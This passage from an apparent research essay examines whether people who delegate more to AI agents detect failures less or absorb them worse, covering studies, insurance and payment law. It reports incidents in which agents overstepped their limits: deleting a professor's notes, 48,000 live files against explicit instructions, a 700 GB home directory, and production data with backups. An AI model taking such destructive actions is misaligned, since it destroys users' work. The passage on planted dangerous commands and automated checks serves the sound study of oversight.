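However, the index doesn't record who wrote a skill or who uses it. A programmer who publishes a bookkeeping skill raises the score for bookkeepers, even if no bookkeeper runs it. The index also correlates much more strongly with a measure of what AI could do in each occupation (0.56) than with actual use of Claude there (0.26), so it is probably better evidence about which tasks suit agents than about which people trust them.

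Who adopts an AI assistant can depend heavily on the product. In *Shopping with a Platform AI Assistant*, Yan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) studied 31 million users of the Chinese travel platform Ctrip, of whom 6.1% had tried its built-in shopping assistant. Adoption was 10.7% among customers aged 50 or over and 4.6% among those under 24, the reverse of the usual pattern for general-purpose AI. Women adopted it slightly more than men, and adoption was 12.8% in a top loyalty tier, compared with 4.7% in a lower one.

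Yan and colleagues point out that frequent customers see the button for the assistant more often, which may explain part of the age gap. Adopters spent more than twice as long logged in as other customers. With controls for such activity, the oldest group was still 4 to 5 percentage points more likely to adopt than the youngest. But this assistant answers questions and suggests products, and the customer does the booking. An older customer who asks it about tourist attractions hasn't granted it any autonomy, and age is a poor proxy for the ability to spot a bad suggestion. The study does show that the early users of coding agents are a poor guide to who will use an agent that a company places inside an app people already have.

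### What people want to delegate

Researchers can use surveys to reach people who don't yet use agents and to ask directly about their knowledge and income. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 289 American adults, each of whom considered nine everyday tasks from a pool of 45 that included booking travel and adjusting a budget.

Respondents rated how much of a task they would want an AI to do if it could do all of it. Trust in the AI was the strongest predictor of their answers. Each extra point of trust was associated with 0.47 points more desired automation on a five-point scale. People also wanted more automation for tasks they had already done with AI and for tasks where they expected to save money. Self-rated knowledge of AI made no clear difference. Richer people tended to want more automation, but this result fell just short of statistical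 significance.

The wording limits what these answers can show. Asking people to imagine an AI that could do the whole task removes much of the risk of failure, which is a main reason to supervise an agent. People can also want an agent to do the work without wanting to leave it unsupervised. One respondent in the survey by Wheeler and colleagues wanted the agent to act "autonomously, but I want to approve and review major changes".

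At Microsoft, Choudhuri and colleagues found that developers with more AI experience accepted more autonomy, as did those with more tolerance for risk. Experience plausibly helps developers detect agents' errors, so it may counteract any adverse selection from risk tolerance. Wu and colleagues asked developers how much autonomy they already grant rather than how much they would accept, but respondents may differ in what they mean by "close supervision."

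*Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) provides the clearest evidence for adverse selection. Across seven studies, people who knew less about AI were generally more receptive to it. In one, 234 undergraduates took a 25-question test on AI and then rated how they would use a text generator for four writing assignments. The five-point scale, which is close to a measure of autonomy, ran from not using it, through letting it write the assignment and then checking the facts, to submitting its text as written. Students who answered ten more questions correctly scored about half a point lower on this scale.

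Tully and colleagues attribute the pattern to a sense that AI is magical, which fades as people learn how it works. Overconfidence in AI doesn't seem to explain it, because the people who knew less also rated AI as less capable and feared it more. These people may therefore differ from the supervisor in the earlier example, who skips reviews after underestimating how often the agent fails.

The pattern reversed for some tasks. In the last study, 1,006 people chose between AI and a human for tasks that either did or didn't seem to need distinctly human traits, such as humour or emotion. With each extra correct answer on the literacy test, the preference for AI fell by 0.12 points for tasks that seemed to need these traits and rose by 0.08 points for the others. Writing personal messages seems closer to the first kind of task, and running commands and sorting files to the second. The study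 didn't test agents, but if the result carries over to them, selection could be adverse for an agent that answers a user's messages and advantageous for one that manages files.

A reanalysis of one of the seven studies narrows the claim further. The study asked 401 people how often they had used five kinds of AI tool in the past six months. *AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?* (Inouzhe Valdes, 2026) reproduced the overall link and separated writing assistants such as ChatGPT from the other tools, which included image generators and health apps. A one-standard-deviation increase in AI literacy went with 32% lower odds of having used the other tools at all. The main analysis found no significant link for writing assistants, although one appeared with the original study's controls.

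Depending on the tool, between 65% and 78% of participants had never used the less familiar ones, so Inouzhe Valdes reads the result as evidence about who tries these tools, not who relies on them. The reanalysis doesn't affect the student study or the reversal. But even if low AI literacy makes people more willing to delegate, literacy is not the same as the ability to detect errors. Someone can know how engineers train a language model and still overlook a command that deletes the wrong folder.

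The coding logs suggest advantageous selection, while the literacy studies suggest adverse selection for some tasks. Both findings could be right, because the logs cover people who already use a coding agent and the literacy studies mostly measure attitudes among people who may never have used one.

| Measure | Population | Direction of selection | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-approve share (Anthropic, February 2026) | Claude Code users who joined after 19 September 2025 | Advantageous, if experience brings skill | Tenure isn't skill, and users with many sessions are survivors |
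| Actions per prompt (Anthropic, June 2026) | About 235,000 Claude Code users | Advantageous | The expertise rating partly reflects supervision |
| Share of decisions left to the agent (Anthropic, June 2026) | The same users | Unclear | Trivial and serious decisions count equally |
| Saved rules and silenced prompts (Anthropic) | Claude Code users, June 2026 | Unknown | No information on users' skill or resources |
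| Tasks moved from people to AI (Epoch AI) | 1,106 employed US adults | Unknown | Light editing may reflect good output or little checking |
| Adoption of a browser agent (Yang and colleagues) | Users of Perplexity's Comet | Advantageous, if richer and more educated users supervise better | Adoption isn't autonomy |
| Similarity of jobs to shared agent skills (Lee and colleagues) | 748 US occupations | Mixed: rises with pay, but falls with pay in the most educated occupations | Doesn't show who uses the skills |
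| Adoption of a shopping assistant (Yan and colleagues) | 31 million Ctrip users | Unclear: older and more loyal customers adopt more | The assistant has little autonomy, and frequent users see it more |
| Accepted autonomy (Choudhuri and colleagues) | 448 Microsoft developers | Mixed: rises with AI experience and risk tolerance | Acceptance may differ from behaviour |
| Desired automation (Wheeler and colleagues) | 289 US adults who had used AI | No clear link with AI knowledge or income | Assumes that the AI can do the task |
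| Receptivity to AI (Tully and colleagues) | Students, online participants and 27 countries | Adverse for human-seeming tasks, advantageous for others | AI literacy isn't detection ability |
| Reported use of AI tools (Inouzhe Valdes) | 401 online participants | Adverse for less familiar tools, uncertain for writing assistants | Mostly shows who tries a tool |

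## Testing whether heavy delegators detect failures

Users who miss a failure usually leave no sign that they missed it, so measuring detection requires failures that someone else has already identified. Planting failures deliberately is the simplest way to get them.

### Planting errors

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people who knew some Python a coding agent and six short programming tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed the supplied tests in two, and in the other two contained a silent error, one the tests didn't catch. In a billing task, for example, the agent's code ignored refunds. A participant could discover this by reading the code or by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should leave a balance of zero. The instructions warned that passing the tests did not guarantee correct code.

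Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent errors. Beginners fixed 17% of theirs, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents had no clear link with success, and people who often delegated multi-step tasks did about as well as those who rarely delegated them. This is the closest anyone has come to testing the claim directly, and the results support neither adverse nor advantageous selection.

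It is a weak test, though. With 36 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.33 to be distinguishable from chance, so the study could miss a moderate link in either direction. It also required participants to know basic Python, which excluded people who can't read code at all.

Planted errors can also mislead because the detection rate depends on the errors as much as on the people. Participants fixed 75% of the billing errors but only 8% of the errors in the hardest task. An analyst comparing heavy and light delegators therefore has to give both groups the same errors.

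People also check more when they expect something to be wrong. Participants saw their results after three tasks, and the share of silent errors they fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. One participant, having failed a task, suspected "a trap in the questions" and checked more thoroughly. A visible failure may have a similar but shorter effect. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent errors that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between, and those 11 came from six people. A third of the tasks in this study contained a silent error, far more than most users would expect from a good agent, so the results may overstate how much people catch in ordinary work.

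### What logs, self-reports and confidence miss

Logging what users review is easier than planting errors, but users often check the work and still miss errors. In 65 of the 71 cases with a silent error, participants did at least one check beyond the required tests. In 23 cases the checks were generic, such as asking the agent to check its own work. In 35 cases a participant produced evidence that exposed the error, and in five of those the participant didn't realize what it meant.

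More activity can accompany worse error detection. On tasks where participants fixed the silent error, they spent 62% of their time not typing, compared with 43% on tasks where they missed it, presumably because they were reading and thinking. They also spent nearly twice as long on tasks where they noticed the error, but they probably spent some of that time repairing it.

Another problem with approval logs is that the prompt may not contain enough information to judge the action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) finds that user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported problems. In 80 of the reports the user had turned prompts off, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. For instance, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains, so a user can read the whole prompt and still approve a harmful action.

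People's ratings of their own thoroughness are more useful for comparing one person's tasks than for comparing different people. Sixteen of Dissanayake and colleagues' participants fixed one silent error and missed the other. On a five-point scale, they rated their thoroughness an average of 0.93 points higher for the task where they fixed the error. But participants who generally rated themselves higher didn't spend more time or run more checks than those who rated themselves lower. The claim about heavy delegators concerns differences between people, so these ratings are a poor way to test it.

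Novices may also be especially likely to overstate their involvement. Before their data-science task, Ma and colleagues asked participants how involved they stay when working with an agent. Seven of the 12 novices were less involved during the task than they had said, and none were more involved. The experts' answers were about right on average. The question was about participants' usual work rather than this task, which could explain part of the gap, but a survey relying on such answers would tend to hide adverse selection.

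People's memories of past failures are no more reliable. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, asked 73 experienced users to describe a time when an agent had let them down, and only 36 gave a specific example. How often people mentioned a kind of failure unprompted did not correlate with how many recognized it from a description. For example, 13 of the 16 people who read about excessive flattery recognized it, but nobody had mentioned it. Participants also rated the most serious kinds of failure as the hardest to notice. So someone who reports few failures may have a reliable agent or may be missing the worst failures.

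People's confidence is also a poor guide to whether they have caught an error. In an early experiment by Perry and colleagues (2023), as Wu and colleagues summarize it, people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code but were more likely to believe it was secure. Coding agents have improved enormously since then, but people are still overconfident. When Dissanayake and colleagues' participants missed a silent error, they rated their confidence in the result at four or five out of five in 79% of cases. Seeing their first-round results barely changed this. The new interface in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* made participants more confident in the agent's answer even when they had missed an error, and they often justified a wrong answer by saying that the agent's process seemed reasonable. Everyone in these two newer studies worked with an agent, so only Perry and colleagues'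 comparison bears on whether AI itself makes people overconfident.

Ma and colleagues come closest to linking confidence with delegation. Before the task, they measured how much participants trusted AI and how comfortable they were delegating to it. People who scored higher were much more confident in their finished work (a correlation of 0.68), but their work was no more complete or valid. It wasn't clearly worse either, so this isn't evidence that comfortable delegators are bad supervisors. People with more expertise in data science tended to be more comfortable delegating (a correlation of 0.51), but this isn't enough to show advantageous selection, because expertise didn't guarantee detection. Of the participants who built a model, seven of nine novices and four of six experts submitted one with the circularity error, and none of those 11 noticed.

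### Do heavy delegators check less?

The most evidence on this comes from Wu and colleagues' August and September 2026 survey of 203 developers. Autonomy in that survey depended more on the developer than on the activity, so the next question is whether developers who grant more autonomy check less or find other ways to protect themselves.

The survey asked how often developers approved seven kinds of action without close review, such as reading passwords or running destructive commands. Wu and colleagues compared each answer with the autonomy the developer granted in each of 11 activities. In 48 of the 77 comparisons, developers who granted more autonomy tended to approve actions without close review more often. The correlations ranged from 0.16 to 0.43, so even the strongest accounts for less than a fifth of the variation.

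Some people choose high numbers whatever the question, which could produce such correlations by itself. But this habit would probably have affected every activity, and autonomy in documentation and research had no significant link with approval habits. Autonomy in planning, architecture and security work was linked with all seven kinds of action.

Heavy delegators could make up for this by restricting what the agent can access or by requiring extra review of risky changes. Wu and colleagues found no sign that they do. None of their 110 comparisons between autonomy and safeguards was significant, although a sample of 203 could miss small differences.

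Developers who knew about the dangers weren't more careful either. Of those who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, so it probably isn't just that heavy users hear about more incidents and approve more casually. Casual approval might instead cause some of the incidents people know about. Developers working on safety-critical systems also reported more approval without close review for six of the seven kinds of action.

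This is the best evidence that heavy delegators pay less attention to permission prompts, but it doesn't establish that they miss more failures. Of all respondents, 57% said they watch the agent's output and step in when needed, so they might catch problems there that they missed at the prompt. Approving a familiar, low-risk command without reading it can also be sensible. The survey didn't cover lists of pre-approved commands, so some developers who rarely approve a prompt carelessly may just see few prompts.

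The answers are also self-reported, and the sample is not representative. Wu and colleagues recruited through social media, referrals and the survey platform Prolific, then cut 583 submissions to 203. The biggest cut removed 251 responses for being completed in under 13 minutes, all from the social media and referral group. Many were probably careless or fraudulent. But people who rush through surveys may also rush through permission prompts, so the screening could have removed some of the developers who matter most here.

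### Who relies too much on AI

If weak performers trust AI too much and strong performers trust it too little, selection would tend to be adverse. Experiments with quiz players and tutors give this idea some support, though neither involved agents that could do damage.

In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran two quiz tournaments in which 23 experienced players formed nine teams and picked AI teammates. On some questions, an AI could answer without consulting anyone, and a wrong answer could lose the team points and its chance to answer. Teams could prevent this by muting the AI, which amounts to withdrawing its autonomy. Eight of the nine teams scored more by muting than they would have by leaving the AI active. The exception was a strong team that muted too aggressively. When teams muted an AI, they did so later than ideal 73% of the time, often after it had already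 lost them points.

On other questions, teams gave their own answer, saw the AIs' suggestions and then made a final choice. One strong team tended to reject good suggestions, one weak team tended to abandon its own correct answers for wrong ones, and middling teams struck the best balance. Nine teams are too few to support a general rule. Quiz players also find out quickly whether an AI was right, and they improved with practice, whereas a user who misses a coding agent's error may not find out for months, if ever.

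In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) compared 47 trained tutors with 48 people from Prolific. Participants judged whether a tutor's praise for a student was effective, with and without advice from an AI that was right 80% of the time. The table gives the results without AI and with the AI's verdict alone. It omits the conditions in which the AI also gave an explanation.

| Measure | Tutors | Non-tutors |
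|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without AI | 69.6% | 71.4% |
| Accuracy with AI advice | 70.3% | 74.2% |
| Followed wrong advice | 66.0% | 75.5% |
| Rejected correct advice | 20.6% | 13.4% |

Non-tutors were worse at catching the AI's mistakes but slightly more accurate overall, because they deferred more often to an AI that was usually right. If both groups kept deferring at these rates, the tutors would be more accurate only if the AI were right less than about 57% of the time. Harmful actions by a coding agent are much rarer than the AI's mistakes here, so a test that scores supervisors on overall accuracy could give the best score to a person who approves everything. The test has to score harmful actions separately, because missing one can do far more damage than blocking a harmless command.

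The tutors were no more accurate than the non-tutors when working alone, so training in tutoring wasn't a sign of skill at this task. The difference may come from how much people trust their own judgement. If so, confident users might reject more of an agent's bad actions without being any better at recognizing them.

### When almost nobody notices

In the largest test of detection, described earlier, Anthropic's 1,053 paid testers caught only 13.6% of the planted dangerous commands, and a smaller share late in a session. Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands. Testers refused six of the 116 commands that the check missed, so human review would have added little.

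People with their own files at stake might do better than these testers. One of Dissanayake and colleagues' participants admitted putting in less effort because the tasks felt low-stakes. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 34% of developers said they step in when an agent is about to run a risky or destructive command, so some people catch these in their own work.

Real users could also do worse than the testers. The testers knew they were being evaluated, though not on what. Dangerous commands are probably much rarer in ordinary work than the test's one per session, and people supervising automation in cockpits and cars struggle to stay alert for rare failures. Anthropic's result is therefore good evidence that a permission prompt doesn't guarantee a careful review, but a poor estimate of how often real users catch a command that threatens their own work.

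Planting such prompts in the real projects of consenting users would give a better estimate. Anthropic changed only the text that testers saw, so approving the command never ran anything dangerous. The same method would work on a user's own machine.

If real users catch as few harmful actions as the testers did, adverse selection in detection can't increase uncaught failures by much. Suppose agents attempt 1,000 harmful actions and users catch 13.6% of them on average, so that 864 get through when everyone delegates equally. In the worst case, all delegation shifts to people who catch nothing, and all 1,000 get through, an increase of 16%. In general, if total delegation and the rate of harmful attempts stay the same, selection can multiply uncaught failures by at most 1/(1 − *d*), where *d* is the average detection rate. If users catch half of all harmful actions on average, selection can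 at most double the number that get through. When detection is low, the harm to users depends more on how much they delegate, how often their agents attempt something harmful, and how severe each failure is than on who catches failures.

Advantageous selection could still matter a lot. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the 13.6% catch rate could mean that everyone catches about one in seven, or that 17% of people catch 80% and the rest catch none. In the second case, uncaught failures would fall from 864 to 200 per 1,000 if only the good detectors delegated. Anthropic's figures don't show which case is true, but a test that gave each person several dangerous commands could.

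The same experiment could test the claim itself if testers also reported how much autonomy they normally grant, or let the researchers record it. One command per person would be enough, because the comparison is between groups. With about 500 heavy delegators and 500 light ones, a gap of five percentage points in their refusal rates would be unlikely to arise by chance.

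## Testing whether heavy delegators can absorb a failure

When nobody stops a harmful action, the loss depends on how much of the damage the user can undo and who pays for the rest. An agent that deletes a folder may cost one user a few minutes and another a year's work. The capacity to absorb such a loss has six parts, and each needs its own measurement:

| Part | What an analyst can measure |
|---|---|
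| Reversibility | Share of the agent's actions that the user could still undo an hour, a day or a week later |
| Backups | Age of the newest copy that the agent can't reach, and the time it takes to restore |
| Savings | Cash on hand, compared with the largest loss the agent could cause |
| Skill or staff | Whether the user, or someone they can call on, can repair the damage, and how fast |
| Insurance | Whether a policy covers agents' mistakes, and how much the user pays before it does |
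| Legal recourse | Whether a seller, bank or provider has to pay the user back, and the deadline for asking |

Let *V* be the value of what a failure destroys or spends, *r* the share the user recovers, *C* the cost of recovering it, and *P* any payment from an insurer or someone else. The loss from one uncaught failure is then

*w* = (1 − *r*)*V* + *C* − *P*

Suppose a freelancer whose time is worth $60 an hour loses files that would take 100 hours to recreate, so *V* is $6,000. A backup that restores 90% of them in three hours cuts the loss to $600 plus $180, or $780. The formula leaves out savings, which determine whether the freelancer can still pay the rent.

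Whether an agent's action can be undone depends on the user's setup as well as on the action. *Cursor Wiped my Entire Computer*, a thread on the forum of the coding agent Cursor, includes advice on recovering deleted files. Recovery is almost impossible on a solid-state drive that clears deleted blocks automatically, but a developer who keeps a copy of the code on a site such as GitHub can download it again.

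A backup also has to be somewhere the agent can't delete it. *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) mentions a Cursor agent that reportedly deleted a company's production data and its backups together. A survey that only asked whether people have backups would have counted that company as protected.

### A mistaken $2,000 purchase

Suppose an agent orders a $2,000 sofa that nobody wanted and charges it to a credit card. One household has $500 in savings and another has $50,000. The card charges 2% a month on unpaid balances. Without a refund, the poorer household spends its savings and pays off the remaining $1,500 at $100 a month, which takes 18 months and adds about $300 in interest. If the seller refunds the money before the card bill is due, the household pays only $50 to send the sofa back.

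| Household savings | Loss without a refund | Loss with a refund |
|---|---|---|
| $500 | $2,300 (460% of savings) | $50 (10%) |
| $50,000 | $2,000 (4% of savings) | $50 (0.1%) |

The poorer household, which can get a refund, loses far less than the richer one, which can't, so an analyst who recorded only savings would misjudge who is exposed. Someone also has to notice the purchase before the refund deadline, so a household that never reads its card statements may be entitled to a refund and still lose the full amount.

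The way the agent pays matters too. If it had used a debit card linked to an account with $500 in it, the bank might have declined the payment. A low balance limits what an agent can spend with a debit card, but not with a credit card.

In dollar terms, the two households have similar reasons to check the agent's purchases, because $2,300 isn't much more than $2,000. The poorer household will check much more only if it gives weight to what losing all its savings would mean, or if its time is worth less. Either would point towards advantageous selection, provided the household realizes the agent could make such a mistake.

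### What decided the loss in three incidents

On 4 November 2026, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber the pages of old lecture notes. He came back from lunch to find that it had deleted his current syllabus and a year of notes on constitutional law. He recovered everything because the files were in Dropbox, which keeps earlier versions, as Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages* also reports. It is unclear how much experience Baude had with agents or which permission setting he used, although he can't have been approving actions while he was at lunch.

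A developer whose story spread in September had no such copy. The developer said in a Reddit post, later deleted, that Claude Code had removed 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*. The agent was rebuilding a test environment that contained junctions, which are Windows pointers to folders stored elsewhere. It treated the junctions as ordinary folders and followed them into the live files, according to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*.

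According to Cross, the developer had explicitly told the agent to change only the copy, though nobody has independently verified the account. The deletion ran at about 470 files a second, so even someone watching the screen could have saved only some of them. It also damaged the project's Git repository so badly that the developer couldn't recover the earlier versions of the files stored there. Reddit users criticized the developer for having no remote backup. SC Media UK did not report the developer's experience or permission setting.

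The third user, Sebastien Guillemot, is a developer who often works with agents. He asked Claude to write a script to delete the temporary files his agents left behind, and told it to simplify its first design. *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that he lost 700 GB of data, including a week's work. Habbe (2026) adds in *AI-assistenten skulle städa datorn* that he lost a development environment he had used for years.

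The failure happened during a safety test. The agent checked that the script would refuse to delete dangerous targets such as Guillemot's home directory. It then reused the same variable when cleaning up after the test, and so deleted the directory. A Ukrainian report, 24 Канал's *Штучний інтелект Claude випадково знищив 700 гігабайтів даних на ПК розробника* (2026), says Guillemot tried to stop the deletion but was too late. He kept no daily backup, but he recovered some of the data from Git, the software-configuration tool Nix and logs of his agent sessions, which a less skilled user might not have managed.

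In each case, the loss depended on whether a copy existed somewhere the agent couldn't damage. Technical experience didn't guarantee one. The developer who used agents all the time lost a week's work, while the professor recovered everything.

Three incidents can't show who is typical, though. Journalists report spectacular losses, while users rarely post about a folder they restored in two minutes and can't post about a missing file they never noticed. The permission setting doesn't predict the size of the loss in such stories. In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, someone who had given the coding agent Codex full access lost one small folder, while another user lost about 700 GB and had to repair the operating system.

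### Are heavy delegators less protected?

Testing this part of the claim requires data on how much autonomy users grant and how well the same users could recover from a failure. Anthropic's figures on auto-approve and saved permission rules don't cover users' savings, employers or backups. Wu and colleagues found no link between autonomy and safeguards such as restricted access, but these safeguards make failures less likely and wouldn't help a user recover a deleted file.

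The available evidence is indirect and weak. In the survey by Wheeler and colleagues, richer people tended to want more automation, which would be advantageous selection, but the link could be due to chance. The payments company Worldpay found that 45% of consumers, and 54% of Gen Z, were ready to let an agent complete a purchase for them. Younger people usually have less saved, so this points towards adverse selection. But people who are ready to let an agent buy something may still want to approve the purchase first, and on the Chinese travel platform Ctrip, older customers adopted the AI assistant most.

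General surveys of savings can't show whether heavy delegators can absorb a failure. In the Federal Reserve's survey of American households for 2024, 63% of adults said they would cover an unexpected $400 expense with cash or its equivalent. Many of the rest would struggle with even a small mistake by an agent, but the survey didn't cover whether they use one. A survey of small businesses' backup habits would have the same limitation unless it also measured how much their agents may do unsupervised.

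Collecting the missing data on absorption may matter more than measuring detection. When users catch as few failures as Anthropic's testers did, selection on detection can increase the number that get through by at most 16%. Selection on absorption can raise the average loss by much more. Suppose 90% of users have backups and lose one hour per uncaught failure, while 10% have none and lose 100 hours. If everyone delegates equally, the average loss is 10.9 hours per uncaught failure. It would be 100 hours, about nine times as much, if only the people without backups delegated, and one hour if only those with backups did.

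The developer of a coding agent could easily collect some of this data. With users' consent, it could record whether a project has a remote copy and when the user last updated that copy, then compare the results across permission settings. In Claude Code, it could compare users who turned the permission prompts back on with users who kept the default.

A better test would be to have users restore a file as it was a week ago, and time them. This would expose people who think they have a backup but don't. With 500 heavy delegators and 500 light ones, a gap of seven percentage points in success rates would be unlikely to arise by chance. The researchers could ask about savings in the same session, using broad brackets because many people won't give an exact figure.

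### Who pays for a wrong purchase

In the United States, the cost of the unwanted sofa depends largely on whether the law treats the payment as authorized. If it doesn't, and the household notifies its bank properly, the most the household can lose is typically $50 on a credit card and up to $500 on a debit card, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025). The poorer household's entire savings are $500. These caps don't apply if the payment counts as authorized.

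Lawyers disagree about how often banks will have to cover losses from agents' payments. The law firm Goodwin argues in *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) that, under the rules for debit cards and bank transfers, a consumer who gives an agent their payment credentials is presumed to have authorized its transfers, even ones that go beyond what the consumer intended. On this reading, a user who never saw the purchase has no better claim than one who approved it by hand. Lande's *New Reg E Liability* (2026), however, warns that agents could dramatically increase what banks owe under the same rules. The Consumer Bankers Association, which represents retail banks, says it is uncertain how the rules apply to agents.

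Credit cards give the user another option. The test for authorization is broad and arguably covers an agent that exceeds its instructions, but Goodwin points out that a cardholder can separately dispute a charge for goods they didn't accept. Refusing the sofa at the door may therefore work even if the agent had authority to buy it. The same user could have good legal recourse when the agent pays by credit card and poor recourse when it pays by bank transfer.

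A customer's loss from an unauthorized payment is usually limited to €50 in the EU and £35 in the UK, but these limits apply only if the customer did not consent to the payment. According to Chargeflow, which sells software for handling payment disputes, no law in force in the US, EU or UK settles whether someone who asks an agent to shop for them has authorized each purchase.

EU and British consumer law lets shoppers cancel most online purchases within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason, so for those purchases it doesn't matter whether the agent had authority. The right covers a standard sofa but usually not one made to order, and it doesn't cover flights or hotel rooms booked for particular dates. An agent that books travel can therefore do more lasting damage than one that buys furniture, even at the same price.

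### Who pays for lost data

People who lose data usually have weaker claims. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and makes its manufacturer liable for certain harm caused by defects, including destroyed or corrupted data. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. But it excludes data used for professional purposes, so it could cover family photos but not a professor's lecture notes or a developer's project. It also excludes purely financial losses, such as the cost of an unwanted sofa.

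A user who relies on the directive also has to show that the product was defective, and an agent's mistake doesn't prove that. Someone who can restore the data for free may have no loss to claim for. So private users without backups would benefit most, and they are among those least able to absorb a failure. A freelancer who keeps work and family files on one laptop could claim for only some of them.

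Customers can recover little under providers' standard terms. One user in *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows* asked OpenAI to consider compensation for expenses and lost time. OpenAI's standard terms of use in 2025 capped its liability at the greater of $100 or what the customer had paid for the service in the previous 12 months. A customer who had paid $20 a month for a year could therefore recover at most $240, or 4% of the $6,000 that the freelancer would lose without a backup. Consumer law can override such caps in some countries. Large companies can negotiate better terms, but they usually also have staff who can restore their files.

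### Where insurers face adverse selection

Businesses can insure against some of these losses, but insurers have begun to withdraw cover. General liability insurance pays when a business injures someone, damages their property or defames them in an advertisement. The standard American policy excludes lost data, so a firm whose agent deletes a client's files would usually need professional liability or cyber insurance instead. Since January 2026, the insurance data company Verisk has offered insurers standard wording that excludes harm connected with generative AI from general liability policies (Independent Agent, *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*).

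It is unclear how many policies now contain such an exclusion. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Insurance Journal, 2026) reports that a Verisk executive who helped write the wording didn't know how many insurers were adopting it. At least six large insurers have also filed their own exclusions with state regulators, according to *Chubb Is Excluding the Risk Its Own CEO Says AI Will Solve* (The Intelligence Council, 2026), while two specialist agencies in the Lloyd's market sell cover for the risks those insurers excluded.

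A business may not know that it has lost coverage for AI. MoneyGeek's *Your Business Insurance May Have Dropped AI Coverage in January 2026* says that many small-business owners are unaware of the change. The law firm Fenwick warns that insurers may narrow coverage through a definition or an application question instead of a conspicuous exclusion. Even a careful reader may be unsure what a policy covers. The insurer Chubb, for example, suggests that brokers discuss with clients whether an exclusion applies when AI is only part of the cause. An analyst who asks businesses whether they are insured should therefore check the policy, because an owner who wrongly expects a payout may let an agent take risks that the business cannot afford.

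Insurers that sell cover for agents' mistakes face adverse selection in the strict sense. Suppose two firms look alike to an insurer. One keeps tested backups and expects to lose $500 a year to its agents' mistakes, while the other lets its agents run on live data without backups and expects to lose $5,000. If the insurer charges both $2,750, the second firm has good reason to buy and the first probably won't, so the insurer loses money. Insurers can avoid this by excluding agents' mistakes from every policy, but then the careful firm has no cover either.

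Insurers try to tell such firms apart by asking more questions. Business Insurance's *Insurers, brokers adjust as AI exclusions emerge* quotes an executive at the insurer Westfield Specialty, who said that applicants used to be asked only whether and how they used AI. Now the insurer also asks which models they use, how they decided to use them, and what checks keep the results accurate.

An insurer would learn more from those questions about a firm whose AI writes reports than about one whose agents take actions. A firm could choose a good model and check every report, yet let an agent change a live database without approval. The insurer could therefore ask what the agents may do without approval, how much they can spend, and when the firm last restored its data from a backup the agents can't reach. It could also require logs, since a firm might turn off permission prompts the day after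 the policy starts.

An insurer that kept firms' answers alongside their claims would have data on autonomy, backups and losses for the same firms, which the usage studies lack. However, the data would include only firms that wanted insurance, and higher claims among heavy delegators could reflect moral hazard as well as selection.

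## Separating who the users are from what autonomy does to them

In May and June 2026, before auto-approve became the default in Claude Code, Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of the flagged sessions in which users approved actions by hand, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that nobody had explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a production database. The share was 2.4% for flagged sessions in which auto-approve ran with the automated check.

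More autonomy was associated with less harm, but users had chosen their own modes. The check may have blocked actions that people would have approved, careful users may have preferred auto-approve, or people may have returned to manual approval for their most dangerous work, as Anthropic still recommends for high-stakes changes to production systems.

A higher failure rate among users who grant more autonomy would also be hard to interpret. Careless people could be more likely to choose autonomy (a selection effect), or the setting itself could lead to more failures (a behavioural effect). Months of uneventful sessions might also have made users less attentive, whatever the setting.

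### The positive correlation test

Chiappori and Salanie (2000), in *Testing for Asymmetric Information in Insurance Markets*, proposed a simple test for insurance: do people who buy more cover also have more accidents, among customers who look alike to the insurer? Let *C* mean that a driver buys comprehensive cover and *A* that the driver has an at-fault accident. The test is whether

P(*C* and *A*) − P(*C*) × P(*A*) > 0

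If cover and accidents were unrelated, the difference would be zero. For agents, *C* becomes granting autonomy and *A* an uncaught failure.

A positive correlation could reflect adverse selection, moral hazard or both. Chiappori and Salanie found almost no correlation between coverage and accidents in French car insurance.

Maliar and Salanié (2024), in *Testing for Asymmetric Information in Insurance with Deep Learning*, reanalysed the French data using neural networks, which can detect patterns the original model would miss. Of 6,333 drivers who had held a licence for at most a year, 5.7% of those with comprehensive cover made an at-fault claim, compared with 7.6% of those with only the compulsory cover. With controls for the driver and the car, the correlation between cover and claims was again about zero. Cohen and Siegelman (2009), in *Testing for Adverse Selection in Insurance Markets*,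 reviewed the evidence and concluded that the correlation exists in some markets and not in others.

The correlation between autonomy and harm can be zero because two large effects cancel out. Suppose a high-autonomy mode causes 3 extra harmful events per 1,000 sessions, but the people who choose it would have 3 fewer than other users if everyone were on manual approval. Both groups then have the same rate of harmful events. A developer who concluded that the mode was harmless and made it the default could see 3 more harmful events per 1,000 sessions among the users who had been on manual approval.

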